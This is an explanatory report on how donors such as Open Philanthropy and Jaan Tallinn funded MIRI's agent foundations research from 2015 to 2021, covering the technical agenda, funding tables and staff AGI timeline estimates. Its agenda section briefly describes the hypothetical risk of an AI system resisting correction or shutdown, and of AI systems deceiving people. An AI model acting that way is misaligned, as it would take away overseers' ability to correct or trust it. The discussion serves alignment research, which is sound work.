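# Philanthropic funding of MIRI's agent foundations research, 2015 to 2021, and the AI timelines it assumed

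## What was MIRI trying to work out, and how can research presuppose a timeline?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger that artificial intelligence more capable than people would pose to them. Between 2015 and 2021 several donors, including the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, paid it to look for a mathematical theory of how a highly reliable artificial agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI called this programme agent foundations. Few people elsewhere were doing similar work, and the theory could help only if it was ready before the machines it described were built. People in the field call the time left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, the runway. A person's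 timeline is their probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Anyone judging the grants therefore has to ask how much runway the research needed, and how much the researchers and donors thought there was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It was not a mathematics institute at first. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". For the first four years the institute was just Yudkowsky. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and through the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality.

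In December 2012, Singularity University bought the conference, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the university (MIRI's announcement of January 2013 gives this as the reason). A larger change followed in the spring, when MIRI's *Strategy for 2013* committed the organisation to less outreach and to mathematical research on "Friendly AI", its term at the time for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. The reasons were practical. Research centres at Oxford and Cambridge were taking on more outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match, few people could do good strategic research at any price, and mathematicians would work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of its appearance. None of these reasons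 depended on when AGI would arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, gave another reason in an October 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy, recorded by Open Philanthropy. He said that somebody had to start making technical progress, since no one else would.

At the end of 2013 the new institute had five full-time staff, only one of whom, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Most of that year's mathematics came from five workshops attended by 35 people, largely graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) describes MIRI as winding down its remaining outreach and strategy work and putting more into the technical agenda.

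### The 2014 agenda

In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they split the problem of building one into three parts.

The largest part of MIRI's research agenda is highly reliable agent design, which is the problem of making a system that dependably pursues any given goal, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Another part is tolerance of human error. Programmers will make mistakes and want to correct them, but a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it achieves nothing once someone switches it off. In the toy version of this problem, researchers try to write down preferences under which an agent shuts down when a person presses a button, yet has no reason to cause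 or prevent the press. The remaining part is learning human values. If someone trains a system on many scenes of happy people labelled "good", the simplest rule that fits the labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the system might then fill the world with smiling puppets.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems on which they could make progress at once, which few others were studying, and which would help with aligned systems in particular. They used these criteria, not a belief that the problems made up the whole of alignment. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave for AI systems to solve later. For example, a programmer can hand computer vision to a capable automated engineer, but not the question of how to stop AI systems from deceiving people if the engineer itself has reasons to deceive.

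Most of the agenda, and nearly all of the later dispute about funding, concerns highly reliable agent design, which aimed for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein explain this aim with the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the final positions. No computer can build the full tree, but the description defines what a chess program should approximate, and without it nobody could explain why a given rule of thumb works. MIRI wanted an equivalent description for reasoning in general.

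### AIXI, the nearest thing to a complete description

Something close to it already existed. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problem by two MIRI researchers, give its rule for choosing the action at turn $k$ out of $m$ turns. Here it is in two steps, with $x_i$ standing for what the agent receives at turn $i$, an observation together with a numerical reward $r_i$:

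$$W = \sum_{q\,:\;q(a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,x_1 \ldots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left( r_k + \cdots + r_m \right) W$$

The first line gives the weight $W$ of one possible course of events. Each $q$ is a program that might be the world, taking in the agent's actions $a$ and putting out observations and rewards. AIXI keeps only the programs whose output matches what has happened so far and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program gets roughly a millionth, so simple explanations count for far more until the evidence rules them out. In the second line, the bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima cover every possible future, averaging over what the world might do and taking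 the best action at each of the agent's turns. At the far left, the agent picks the action with the highest total.

The rule is "complete" in the sense that it covers learning, prediction and planning together and leaves nothing for an engineer to tune by feel. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, more precisely, that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every world, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over worlds with those simplicity weights.

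AIXI is also uncomputable, which Hutter calls its major drawback, but MIRI's main complaint was that it solves a different problem from the one a real machine would face. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, who is like AIXI, is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and her choices are events in it. An AI system running on a physical computer is in Emmy's position. Each of the four topics in highly reliable agent design addresses a problem that arises when a theory suited to Alexei is applied to Emmy.

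### The four topics

**A world that contains the reasoner.** AIXI learns by keeping a list of possible worlds and ruling out those that don't fit its observations. Emmy can't do this because her head can't hold a full, accurate model of even one world that contains her. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should replace the list, that is, which worlds count as possible for an agent that must be part of them, and which of those count as simple.

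One way to try to patch AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show that this can fail even in a world that only echoes back the agent's last action. On some sequences of actions, the patched agent never settles on the right prediction. However, an adversary chose those sequences, and the agent's own policy might never produce them. A corrected version of the mathematics also does learn worlds of this kind, if no chance is involved. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a variant that MIRI researchers built in 2015, which they call "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach", though it too assumes unlimited computation.

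**Decisions when copies or predictors exist.** In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. The two cannot physically affect each other, so ordinary causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and recommends defection. But the copies are bound to make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. To choose correctly, the agent needs to know what else would be different if its own program gave a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory account of that. Such an account would also need to cover an opponent that runs the same procedure in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's move only 98% of the time.

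There is an odder case in which the agent has no opponent at all. Offer it a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, it takes the five. The reasoning goes like this:

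1. Let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get zero".
2. If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the five.
3. $P$ would then be true. The part about the five is correct, and the part about the ten is true by default, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true.
4. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this fact about itself.
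5. Löb's theorem, a result of 1955, says that whenever a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can prove $P$ outright.

The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the five dollars instead of the ten. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't solve the problem. An agent certain that it won't take the ten gives that action probability zero, so calculating the expected value of taking it requires dividing zero by zero.

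**Logical uncertainty.** A ball dropped into a sealed box comes out of one of two chutes, depending on the contraption inside. Someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box can use ordinary probability to predict where the ball will come out. Someone with the complete blueprint may still not know, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this second person's uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of his beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Any machine trying to work out what a piece of software will do, or what its own plan implies, is in the same position as the person with the blueprint.

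Mathematicians had studied part of the problem since the 1950s by assigning probabilities to sentences of logic. The difficulty is choosing the initial probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein report that Hutter and three colleagues had defined an initial distribution with attractive properties, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had then proved that no computer program could approximate it. MIRI's best-known later result, the logical induction method of 2016, is on the same topic.

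**Trusting a more capable successor.** MIRI named this topic Vingean reflection after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Engineers can check that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they can't list in advance the orders an AI general would give in a war, because anyone who could do that wouldn't need the AI. An AI system that improves itself, or builds a better one, faces the same difficulty with its successor. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound.

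Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is also a problem here. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the consistency of a successor's reasoning if the successor uses the same system. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. By 2014 there were partial solutions in toy models.

### Why understand first?

Dewey later led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In 2017 he published his own summary of why MIRI thought this mattered, after he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write more detailed versions that did not persuade them. In his summary, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough. Without a satisfying description of how such a system should reason and decide, its designers don't know what they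 are doing and will make many mistakes, and even minor design mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. To avoid catastrophe, they therefore need to understand what they are doing before they build the system.

The argument rests on the record of basic science. Dewey mentions Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, who studied things that puzzled them and discovered truths that nobody could have requested in advance. The argument includes no particular disaster that, say, a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent.

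Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, replied that this was a decent summary, but he reworded the step about minor mistakes to say that many mistakes that look small early in the design leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the front. It looked like a detail, but it was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares thought a bad design was less likely to cause a catastrophe than to leave the team unable to get AGI working at all, or with a system they could plainly see was misaligned but couldn't fix "in any reasonable amount of time".

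The rewording matters because it makes the argument depend on how much time developers have. In Dewey's version the danger is an error that goes unnoticed, whereas in Soares's version the developers can see that something is wrong but lack the time to fix it. The same fault would be a nuisance for a team with ten years and possibly fatal for a team with six months and a competitor.

Neither version settles what the finished theory would be for. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that supporters had been making four different cases, often without saying which. The most modest is that the research produces useful insights along the way. Another is that alignment is hopeless until someone clears up confusions about agency, which the research does even if it never produces an exact theory. The other two cases require an exact theory.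 In one, it must be precise enough for people to build a safe agent from the ground up. In the other, it must be precise enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that other people have built by methods they don't understand. Rice and Manheim compare the difference to that between "there exists" and "for all" in logic, because a theory for building has to work for at least one advanced system, while a theory for predicting has to work for every one.

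### Three ways to presuppose a timeline

People who say that research like this "assumes long timelines" can mean any of three things.

People who say that research presupposes a long timeline may mean that the researchers expect AGI to arrive late. The evidence for that is what the researchers said and wrote. Or they may mean that the work needs many years to finish. A thirty-year programme is of little use if AGI arrives in ten, unless the unfinished work already helps. But someone can reasonably take on such a programme without expecting to have thirty years, if they think there is a one in five chance of having that long and see nothing else worth doing if AGI comes sooner.

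Finally, research can presuppose a timeline indirectly, when its results may be useful only if advanced AI turns out to work differently from present systems. AI that arrives soon will probably resemble what laboratories are already building, whereas forty years would leave time for the methods to change. So this condition is more likely to hold if AI comes late.

Research can depend on AI arriving later than the researchers expect, as an invented case shows. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will arrive within ten years. Its theory has a 10% chance of applying to a system that arrives that early and a 50% chance of applying to one that arrives later. The chance that the theory ever applies is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22%. Late arrival accounts for 15 of those 22 points, or about two thirds, even though the group considers it unlikely and would truthfully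 deny having long timelines.

The 2014 agenda touches on all three meanings. Soares and Fallenstein ask why anyone should begin now "if smarter-than-human AI is likely to be decades away", which sounds as if they expect it to arrive late, though they present this as a question a reader might raise. They don't estimate how long the work would take, and advise only starting as soon as possible. They expect the research to help whether such systems come "in ten years or in one hundred years".

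That last claim is about when AI will arrive and leaves open how it will be designed. Soares and Fallenstein allow that developers might reach superintelligence with "poorly understood heuristics", and they think it unlikely that anyone could then align the result. They hoped for a theory that would help people both design safe systems and evaluate them. If AI came early and was built from such heuristics, the theory could help with design only if developers were willing to stop and start again on other principles, and with evaluation only if it applied to systems that were not built with it in mind.

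## Who paid for MIRI's work between 2015 and 2021?

Donors gave MIRI about $53 million between 2015 and 2021, and MIRI spent about $30 million. Most of the difference came from two cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021, too late to pay for much of the work of those years. Until then MIRI relied on grants from Open Philanthropy and gifts from individuals, a few of them very large. The length of a grant and any limit on how fast MIRI could spend it are mostly weak evidence of how much time the donor thought was left for the research.

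### Income, spending and reserves

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the yearly figures from MIRI's federal tax returns. In the table below, reserves are MIRI's net assets (what it owned less what it owed) at the end of the year. Dividing reserves by that year's spending overstates how long they would last if an organisation is growing, so another column divides them by the following year's spending. Open Philanthropy's share is an estimate because its grants ran for several years and MIRI received them in instalments.

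| Year | Contributions | Spending | Reserves at year end | Reserves ÷ that year's spending | Reserves ÷ next year's spending | Open Philanthropy's share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.58M | $1.65M | $2.26M | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0% |
| 2016 | $2.28M | $1.76M | $3.10M | 1.8 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 2017 | $5.85M | $2.12M | $7.65M | 3.6 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 2018 | $5.52M | $3.66M | $8.91M | 2.4 | 1.5 | 23% |
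| 2019 | $4.55M | $6.05M | $8.62M | 1.4 | 1.1 | 62% |
| 2020 | $7.63M | $7.72M | $9.56M | 1.2 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 2021 | $25.77M | $6.81M | $29.61M | 4.4 | 5.6 | 15% |

MIRI spent nearly all its income in 2015, ending the year with a $6,794 surplus. By 2020 its annual spending had more than quadrupled.

MIRI had not planned to grow that fast, and to a fair extent it did so because donors gave more than it expected. MIRI (2017) told supporters that December that it had previously aimed to grow slowly to a budget of $3–4 million and then hold steady with 13 to 17 research staff. It now wanted to hire about ten more researchers in two years, mostly software engineers, and forecast budgets of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. It actually spent $3.66 million and $6.05 million. MIRI (2018) attributed the 2018 overspend to donations far above its expectations, which let it recruit more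 widely. By then it had raised its 2019 estimate to $4.8 million, excluding the cost of moving offices, which it expected to be very large.

MIRI's reserves were never excessive before 2021. At the end of 2017 they would have covered 3.6 years of spending at that year's rate, but only 2.1 years at the 2018 rate. MIRI aimed to hold only one year of spending until 2017, then raised the target to a year and a half because it had grown. It calls this money its "runway" in fundraising posts, but the term does not refer to the time left before AGI. A charity would want about eighteen months of salaries in the bank whether it expected AGI in ten years or fifty, so the reserves are weak evidence of MIRI's timelines.

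### The main gifts

The amounts below come from announcements and donor lists on MIRI's website and from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Length | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | about $250,000 | one to three years | one research project |
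| 2016 | Blake Borgeson | $300,000 | single gift | none stated |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | one year | none (general support) |
| 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01M | single gift | none stated |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | three years | none (general support) |
| 2017 and later, before May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | about $1.03M | several gifts | none stated |
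| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | two years | none (general support) |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | two years | none (general support) |
| April 2020 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 | not stated | none stated |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | not stated | none stated |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15,592,829 | five years | at most $2.5M a year until 2025 |
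| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | single gift | none stated |

Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a separate project on retraining programmers.

### Open Philanthropy

Before 2015 MIRI's largest donor was the Thiel Foundation, the charity of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, which gave $1,627,000 in all. As of November 2021, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed the foundation among past supporters, meaning it had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. Open Philanthropy replaced it as MIRI's largest donor.

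Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in August 2016, was for $500,000, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it because it doubted that the research would do much to reduce AI risk. The $500,000 was still the largest grant MIRI had received. It came soon after Blake Borgeson, a private donor who later joined MIRI's board, gave $300,000, and the two gifts made up about a third of that year's contributions.

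The October 2017 grant was for $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures reported that MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff. A February 2019 grant supplemented it, and Open Philanthropy increased the 2019 grant to $2,652,500 that November.

The largest grant, announced in MIRI (2020), was $7,703,750 over two years. About $6.24 million was to come from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from a new partner, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then ended the partnership with Delo, and other funders covered his share, so MIRI received the same amount. MIRI estimated that this grant and the last of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The prediction was accurate, since MIRI spent $14.5 million in those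 two years and the $8.76 million it received from these grants was 60% of that.

The four general grants and the retraining money add up to $14,756,250. MIRI's running total of Open Philanthropy's funding was $14,758,050 in November 2021, so no sizeable grant is missing.

Estimating the share for each year takes some guesswork because MIRI did not book whole multi-year grants in advance. The October 2017 grant arrived at $1.25 million a year. About $1.06 million of the 2019 award was left for 2020, so the rest must have come in 2019. The 2020 grant cannot all have arrived that year, because adding it to the $1.06 million gives more than MIRI's total contributions for 2020. The table assumes that the 2020 grant arrived in two equal halves. It leaves out the $150,000 for retraining, which would change any one year's share by only a few percentage points.

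On these assumptions, Open Philanthropy supplied a bit over a fifth of MIRI's contributions from 2016 to 2018 and nearly two thirds in 2019 and 2020. Its share over the seven years was only 28% because the total includes the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021, which MIRI had barely begun to spend. Open Philanthropy's grants equal about half of the $29.8 million that MIRI actually spent. MIRI pooled its donations, so nobody can say which donor paid for which salary, but without Open Philanthropy it would have had to stay far smaller or find another donor of the same size.

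None of these grants ran for more than three years, which is common for general support. A funder who expected a research programme to take thirty years might still fund it two or three years at a time.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn's giving is harder to trace because some of it may have reached MIRI through other organisations. The November 2021 edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists him at $1,085,447. This lifetime total includes any gifts before 2015 and any matching money his gifts attracted, so he gave at most that much in his own name during the period. The current edition, from April 2026, lists him at $1,631,447, so another $546,000 came after November 2021.

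The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to human survival, gave MIRI $1,101,000 by November 2021 and has given nothing since. Tallinn has been one of BERI's donors, but BERI made these grants itself. MIRI had been counting on $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 but received $300,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money to MIRI. It asks a group of recommenders to assess applicants, then passes their recommendations to Tallinn and other donors, who supply the money. By July 2022 it had given MIRI nearly $900,000, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The fund is missing from MIRI's November 2021 list but appears in the 2026 list with $3,372,000. MIRI may have listed the earlier grants under the name of whoever paid them,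 which would often have been Tallinn. If so, adding the fund's $900,000 to his own total would count some money twice.

Tallinn mattered to MIRI, but he gave much less than Open Philanthropy. About $1.1 million clearly came from him. Adding BERI's money brings the total to $2.2 million, and adding the fund's as well brings it to at most $3.1 million, which is 6% of what MIRI received in the period and about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy gave.

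Fortune (2020) lists MIRI among the many causes he supported, but does not include his reasons for giving to MIRI in particular. He also co-founded two research centres on existential risk, one at Cambridge and one in Massachusetts, gave to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was an early backer of OpenAI. Someone who gives this widely need not have a firm view about whether one group's research will be ready in time.

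### Cryptocurrency donors and the spending cap

Holders of cryptocurrency gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy did, about $22 million, but nearly all of it came at the end.

The earlier wave came in 2017, when an anonymous investor gave $1.01 million in ether, the Ethereum network's currency, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin supported MIRI's December fundraiser. MIRI had already raised about $3.16 million that year when the fundraiser began, and it reported $5.85 million for the whole year on its tax return, so roughly $2.7 million must have come in the last weeks. The fundraiser passed all three of its targets, the highest of which was $1.25 million.

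MIRI received two much larger gifts in 2021. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced them on 13 May. An anonymous investor had given 3,001 units of MKR, a voting token in the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The day before the announcement, Buterin had sent 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. He gave much more to other causes. *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, a discussion thread from that month, also mentions $330 million for the Methuselah Foundation, which works against ageing, and a billion dollars for Covid relief in India, though mostly in newer currencies whose price collapsed when people heard of the donations.

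MIRI's records are inconsistent about the anonymous investor. Its 2021 announcement says the donor of the MKR also gave the $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* dates the 2021 donor's earlier gift to 2018 and attributes the 2017 gift to someone else. The $1.01 million certainly arrived in 2017, because MIRI counted it in its fundraising post that December. The announcement may have left out another large gift in 2018. MIRI received $5.52 million in contributions that year, and over $3 million remains after subtracting Open Philanthropy's instalment and the autumn fundraiser.

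The MKR gift is the only one with a known yearly spending cap. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The yearly maximum would cover a bit over a third of MIRI's 2021 spending.

MIRI seems to have used the full allowance. At the end of 2021 it held $13.97 million in donor-restricted funds, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes tax returns. That is $0.9 million more than the MKR money left after one year's allowance, presumably because of other, smaller restricted gifts. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024) lists restricted funds of $11.58 million at the end of 2022 and $9.01 million a year later. Its *Independent Auditor's Report for 2025* lists $6.25 million at the end of 2024 and $0.2 million at the end of 2025, by which time the cap was gone.

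A cap of this kind is better evidence of a donor's expectations than a grant's length, because the donor has chosen to hold money back. Someone who was confident in 2021 that AGI would arrive by 2023 would have had little reason to withhold $8 million until 2024 and 2025. The donor must have thought there was a decent chance that MIRI would still have useful work to do four years later. That is a much weaker belief than expecting AGI to take decades, and there are other reasons for a cap. The gift was more than twice MIRI's annual spending, and a donor might want to stop a small institute from hiring too fast. MIRI gave no reason for the cap in its announcement, and it mentioned no cap on Buterin's gift, which came at the same time.

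Elon Musk had put a similar condition on the money behind the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant. He gave the institute $10 million, and it had to pay out the part set aside for its first round of grants evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy found this inconvenient because projects lasting only one or two years would have left part of the budget unspent, and it added $1,186,000 of its own partly to get around the problem. In the same write-up, it called it plausible that AI would match people at a wide range of tasks "sometime this century", a timeline compatible with almost any spending schedule.

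### Small donors and fundraisers

MIRI depended on its annual fundraisers until it began receiving large grants. Its summer 2015 fundraiser, the most successful it had run until then, raised $631,957 from 263 people (Soares, 2015), or 40% of that year's contributions. The 2018 fundraiser raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018), short of the $1.2 million MIRI had hoped for. The 2018 total was about 50% more than in 2015 but only 17% of the year's contributions.

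Two of the fundraisers involved professional poker players. In 2017 MIRI was one of ten charities in a matching challenge that the player Dan Smith ran with Martin and Tom Crowley, and it reached its limit of $300,000 in matched donations. In 2018 Smith and three other players offered to match up to $200,000 in gifts to MIRI and to the charity that helped run the scheme.

Most of the larger individual donors came from the software world. By November 2021, Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems, had given $773,137, Loren Merritt, a developer of the x264 video software, had given $750,000, and Edwin Evans, who chaired MIRI's board, had given $564,197. The bloggers Scott Siskind and Zvi Mowshowitz, both well known among readers of Yudkowsky's essays, gave smaller amounts, as did several MIRI employees. Some small donations reached MIRI through the Long-Term Future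 Fund, which pools money from the effective altruism movement and had given $678,994.

In December 2017, when its reserves were stronger than ever, MIRI told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to consider funding other projects. It added that it knew of none where extra money would do more good.

### How much of it was for agent foundations?

Funders earmarked very little of the money for agent foundations. All four of Open Philanthropy's large grants were for general support, which MIRI could spend as it chose. MIRI (2016) said the first would fund work on its agent foundations agenda and a newer machine learning agenda, but Good Ventures records no such condition.

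The grant most clearly earmarked for agent foundations research came from the Future of Life Institute. Its 2015 competition drew nearly 300 applicants and funded 37 projects, including one by Benja Fallenstein at MIRI on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, the subject of the agenda Fallenstein had written with Soares the year before. According to MIRI's donor list, the institute gave $250,252 in total, less than half a percent of MIRI's contributions from 2015 to 2021. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, earmarked $150,000 for stipends of three to six months so that programmers could leave their jobs and move into AI safety.

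At the end of 2018, MIRI's net assets were also mostly unrestricted, with restrictions on only $424,083 of the $8.9 million, according to the tax return in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

MIRI's use of its freedom changed during the period. In 2015 and 2016 it was a small mathematical group that spent $3.4 million in total. A good part of that must have gone to agent foundations, although the machine learning agenda took some of it. From 2017 MIRI also pursued new lines of research that needed programmers. In its 2018 return it said these included a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and work on making parts of an AI system's thinking transparent. Agent foundations work continued, and MIRI listed *Embedded Agency*, the survey by Demski and Garrabrant, among the year's publications. But it told applicants in November 2018 that it was hiring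 for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" than for the new work.

MIRI never published how it split its spending between agent foundations and its other work. The timing suggests that agent foundations received well under half of the $29.8 million, because MIRI spent almost 70% of that sum from 2019 to 2021, after it had started hiring engineers. The larger grants of those years paid for whatever MIRI thought most useful, and a growing part of that was software. Edward Kmett, a developer in the programming language Haskell, was MIRI's best-paid employee in each year from 2018 to 2021, and he earned $599,902 in 2021.

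## How long did MIRI think it had?

Because donors attached few conditions to their gifts, MIRI could spend the money according to its own view of when AGI would arrive, but its researchers disagreed about the date. In 2013 their personal medians (the year by which someone thinks AGI is as likely as not to exist) ranged from about 2035 to 2083. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that staff had moved towards earlier dates, though they still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. MIRI's main public argument for starting early was that nobody could know the date. That argument supports any kind of safety research, whereas the choice of agent foundations depended more on how soon AGI would come and what it would be like. In 2016 MIRI began a second agenda in case AGI came soon and resembled existing machine learning.

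### What people at MIRI expected in 2013

In May 2013 MIRI published *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay by Muehlhauser that starts from a 2009 conversation between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people would build a self-improving AI in the next one to ten decades. Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser considered this the disagreement that mattered for policy, because people should get to work if AI had a good chance of arriving within several decades, but could worry about something else if it was thousands of years away.

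He then reviewed the available forecasting methods and found them all weak. Most surveys had sampled enthusiasts, such as people attending conferences on machine intelligence. The most common answer in a more representative survey, from 1973, was "more than 50 years", which was holding up well but could mean anything from several decades to several millennia. Computing power grew predictably, but AI also needs software, and software progress was uneven. Extrapolating from past progress had worked once, for chess. It gave almost exactly the right year for a program to beat the human champion, 1997, which only one of 43 people at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship had guessed correctly. But nobody had a measure of progress that could be extrapolated to AGI in the same way.

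Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. Taken literally, this requires at least a 30% chance of arrival after 2043 and at least a 30% chance of arrival before 2113, which is compatible with almost any median estimate. In *How We're Predicting AI*, which MIRI also published, Armstrong and Sotala had collected 95 dated predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another. They argued that there were strong theoretical reasons to expect such forecasts to be poor.

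Individuals at MIRI gave estimates when asked. In 2013 Muehlhauser's median was about 2065, assuming that science did not come to a general halt. He said that published progress in AI had never changed his estimate. It had changed only when he learned how badly governments and other elites had dealt with the causes of the 2008 financial crisis, which made him expect slower growth and so a somewhat later date. He recalled Yudkowsky's median as around 2035. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle, averaged his own last few predictions and got 2083, which astonished Yudkowsky.

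Their accounts of what they would do differently are more revealing than the medians. Yudkowsky said that if he believed Shulman's date, he would be hugely relieved. He would put nearly all his time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and write more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He might still work on AI, but mainly for the benefit of his successors. Someone who expected AGI in about 2025 asked Muehlhauser the opposite question. He said that if MIRI had believed that, it would have dropped long-term investments such as the training organisation and the forecasting research. It would have tried to convince every wealthy person it knew that AI was near, spent the money on the best mathematicians willing to join, and done almost nothing except in-house research.

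Muehlhauser would have put more into mathematics if he had thought AGI was close, though he allowed that Yudkowsky and others might have had different ideas. Yudkowsky would have put less into AI if he had thought it was far away. Both answers go against the common assumption that people choose theoretical work because they think they have plenty of time, but they don't show that the work would have been ready in time. The questioner, a systems engineer, had argued that abstract work on a provably safe design is worth nothing until somebody finishes it, and he doubted that anybody would finish it in time. He wanted researchers to study safety in the AGI designs that people were already trying to build. Muehlhauser's list of emergency measures didn't include such research.

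### Why start in 2014?

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda explains in under a page why anyone should work on these problems when AI is probably decades away. They granted that superintelligent systems were "still firmly in the domain of futurism" and that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but they thought making no preparations was a substantially greater risk. They had also found some unanswered questions on which progress looked possible right away, so they thought the responsible course was to begin.

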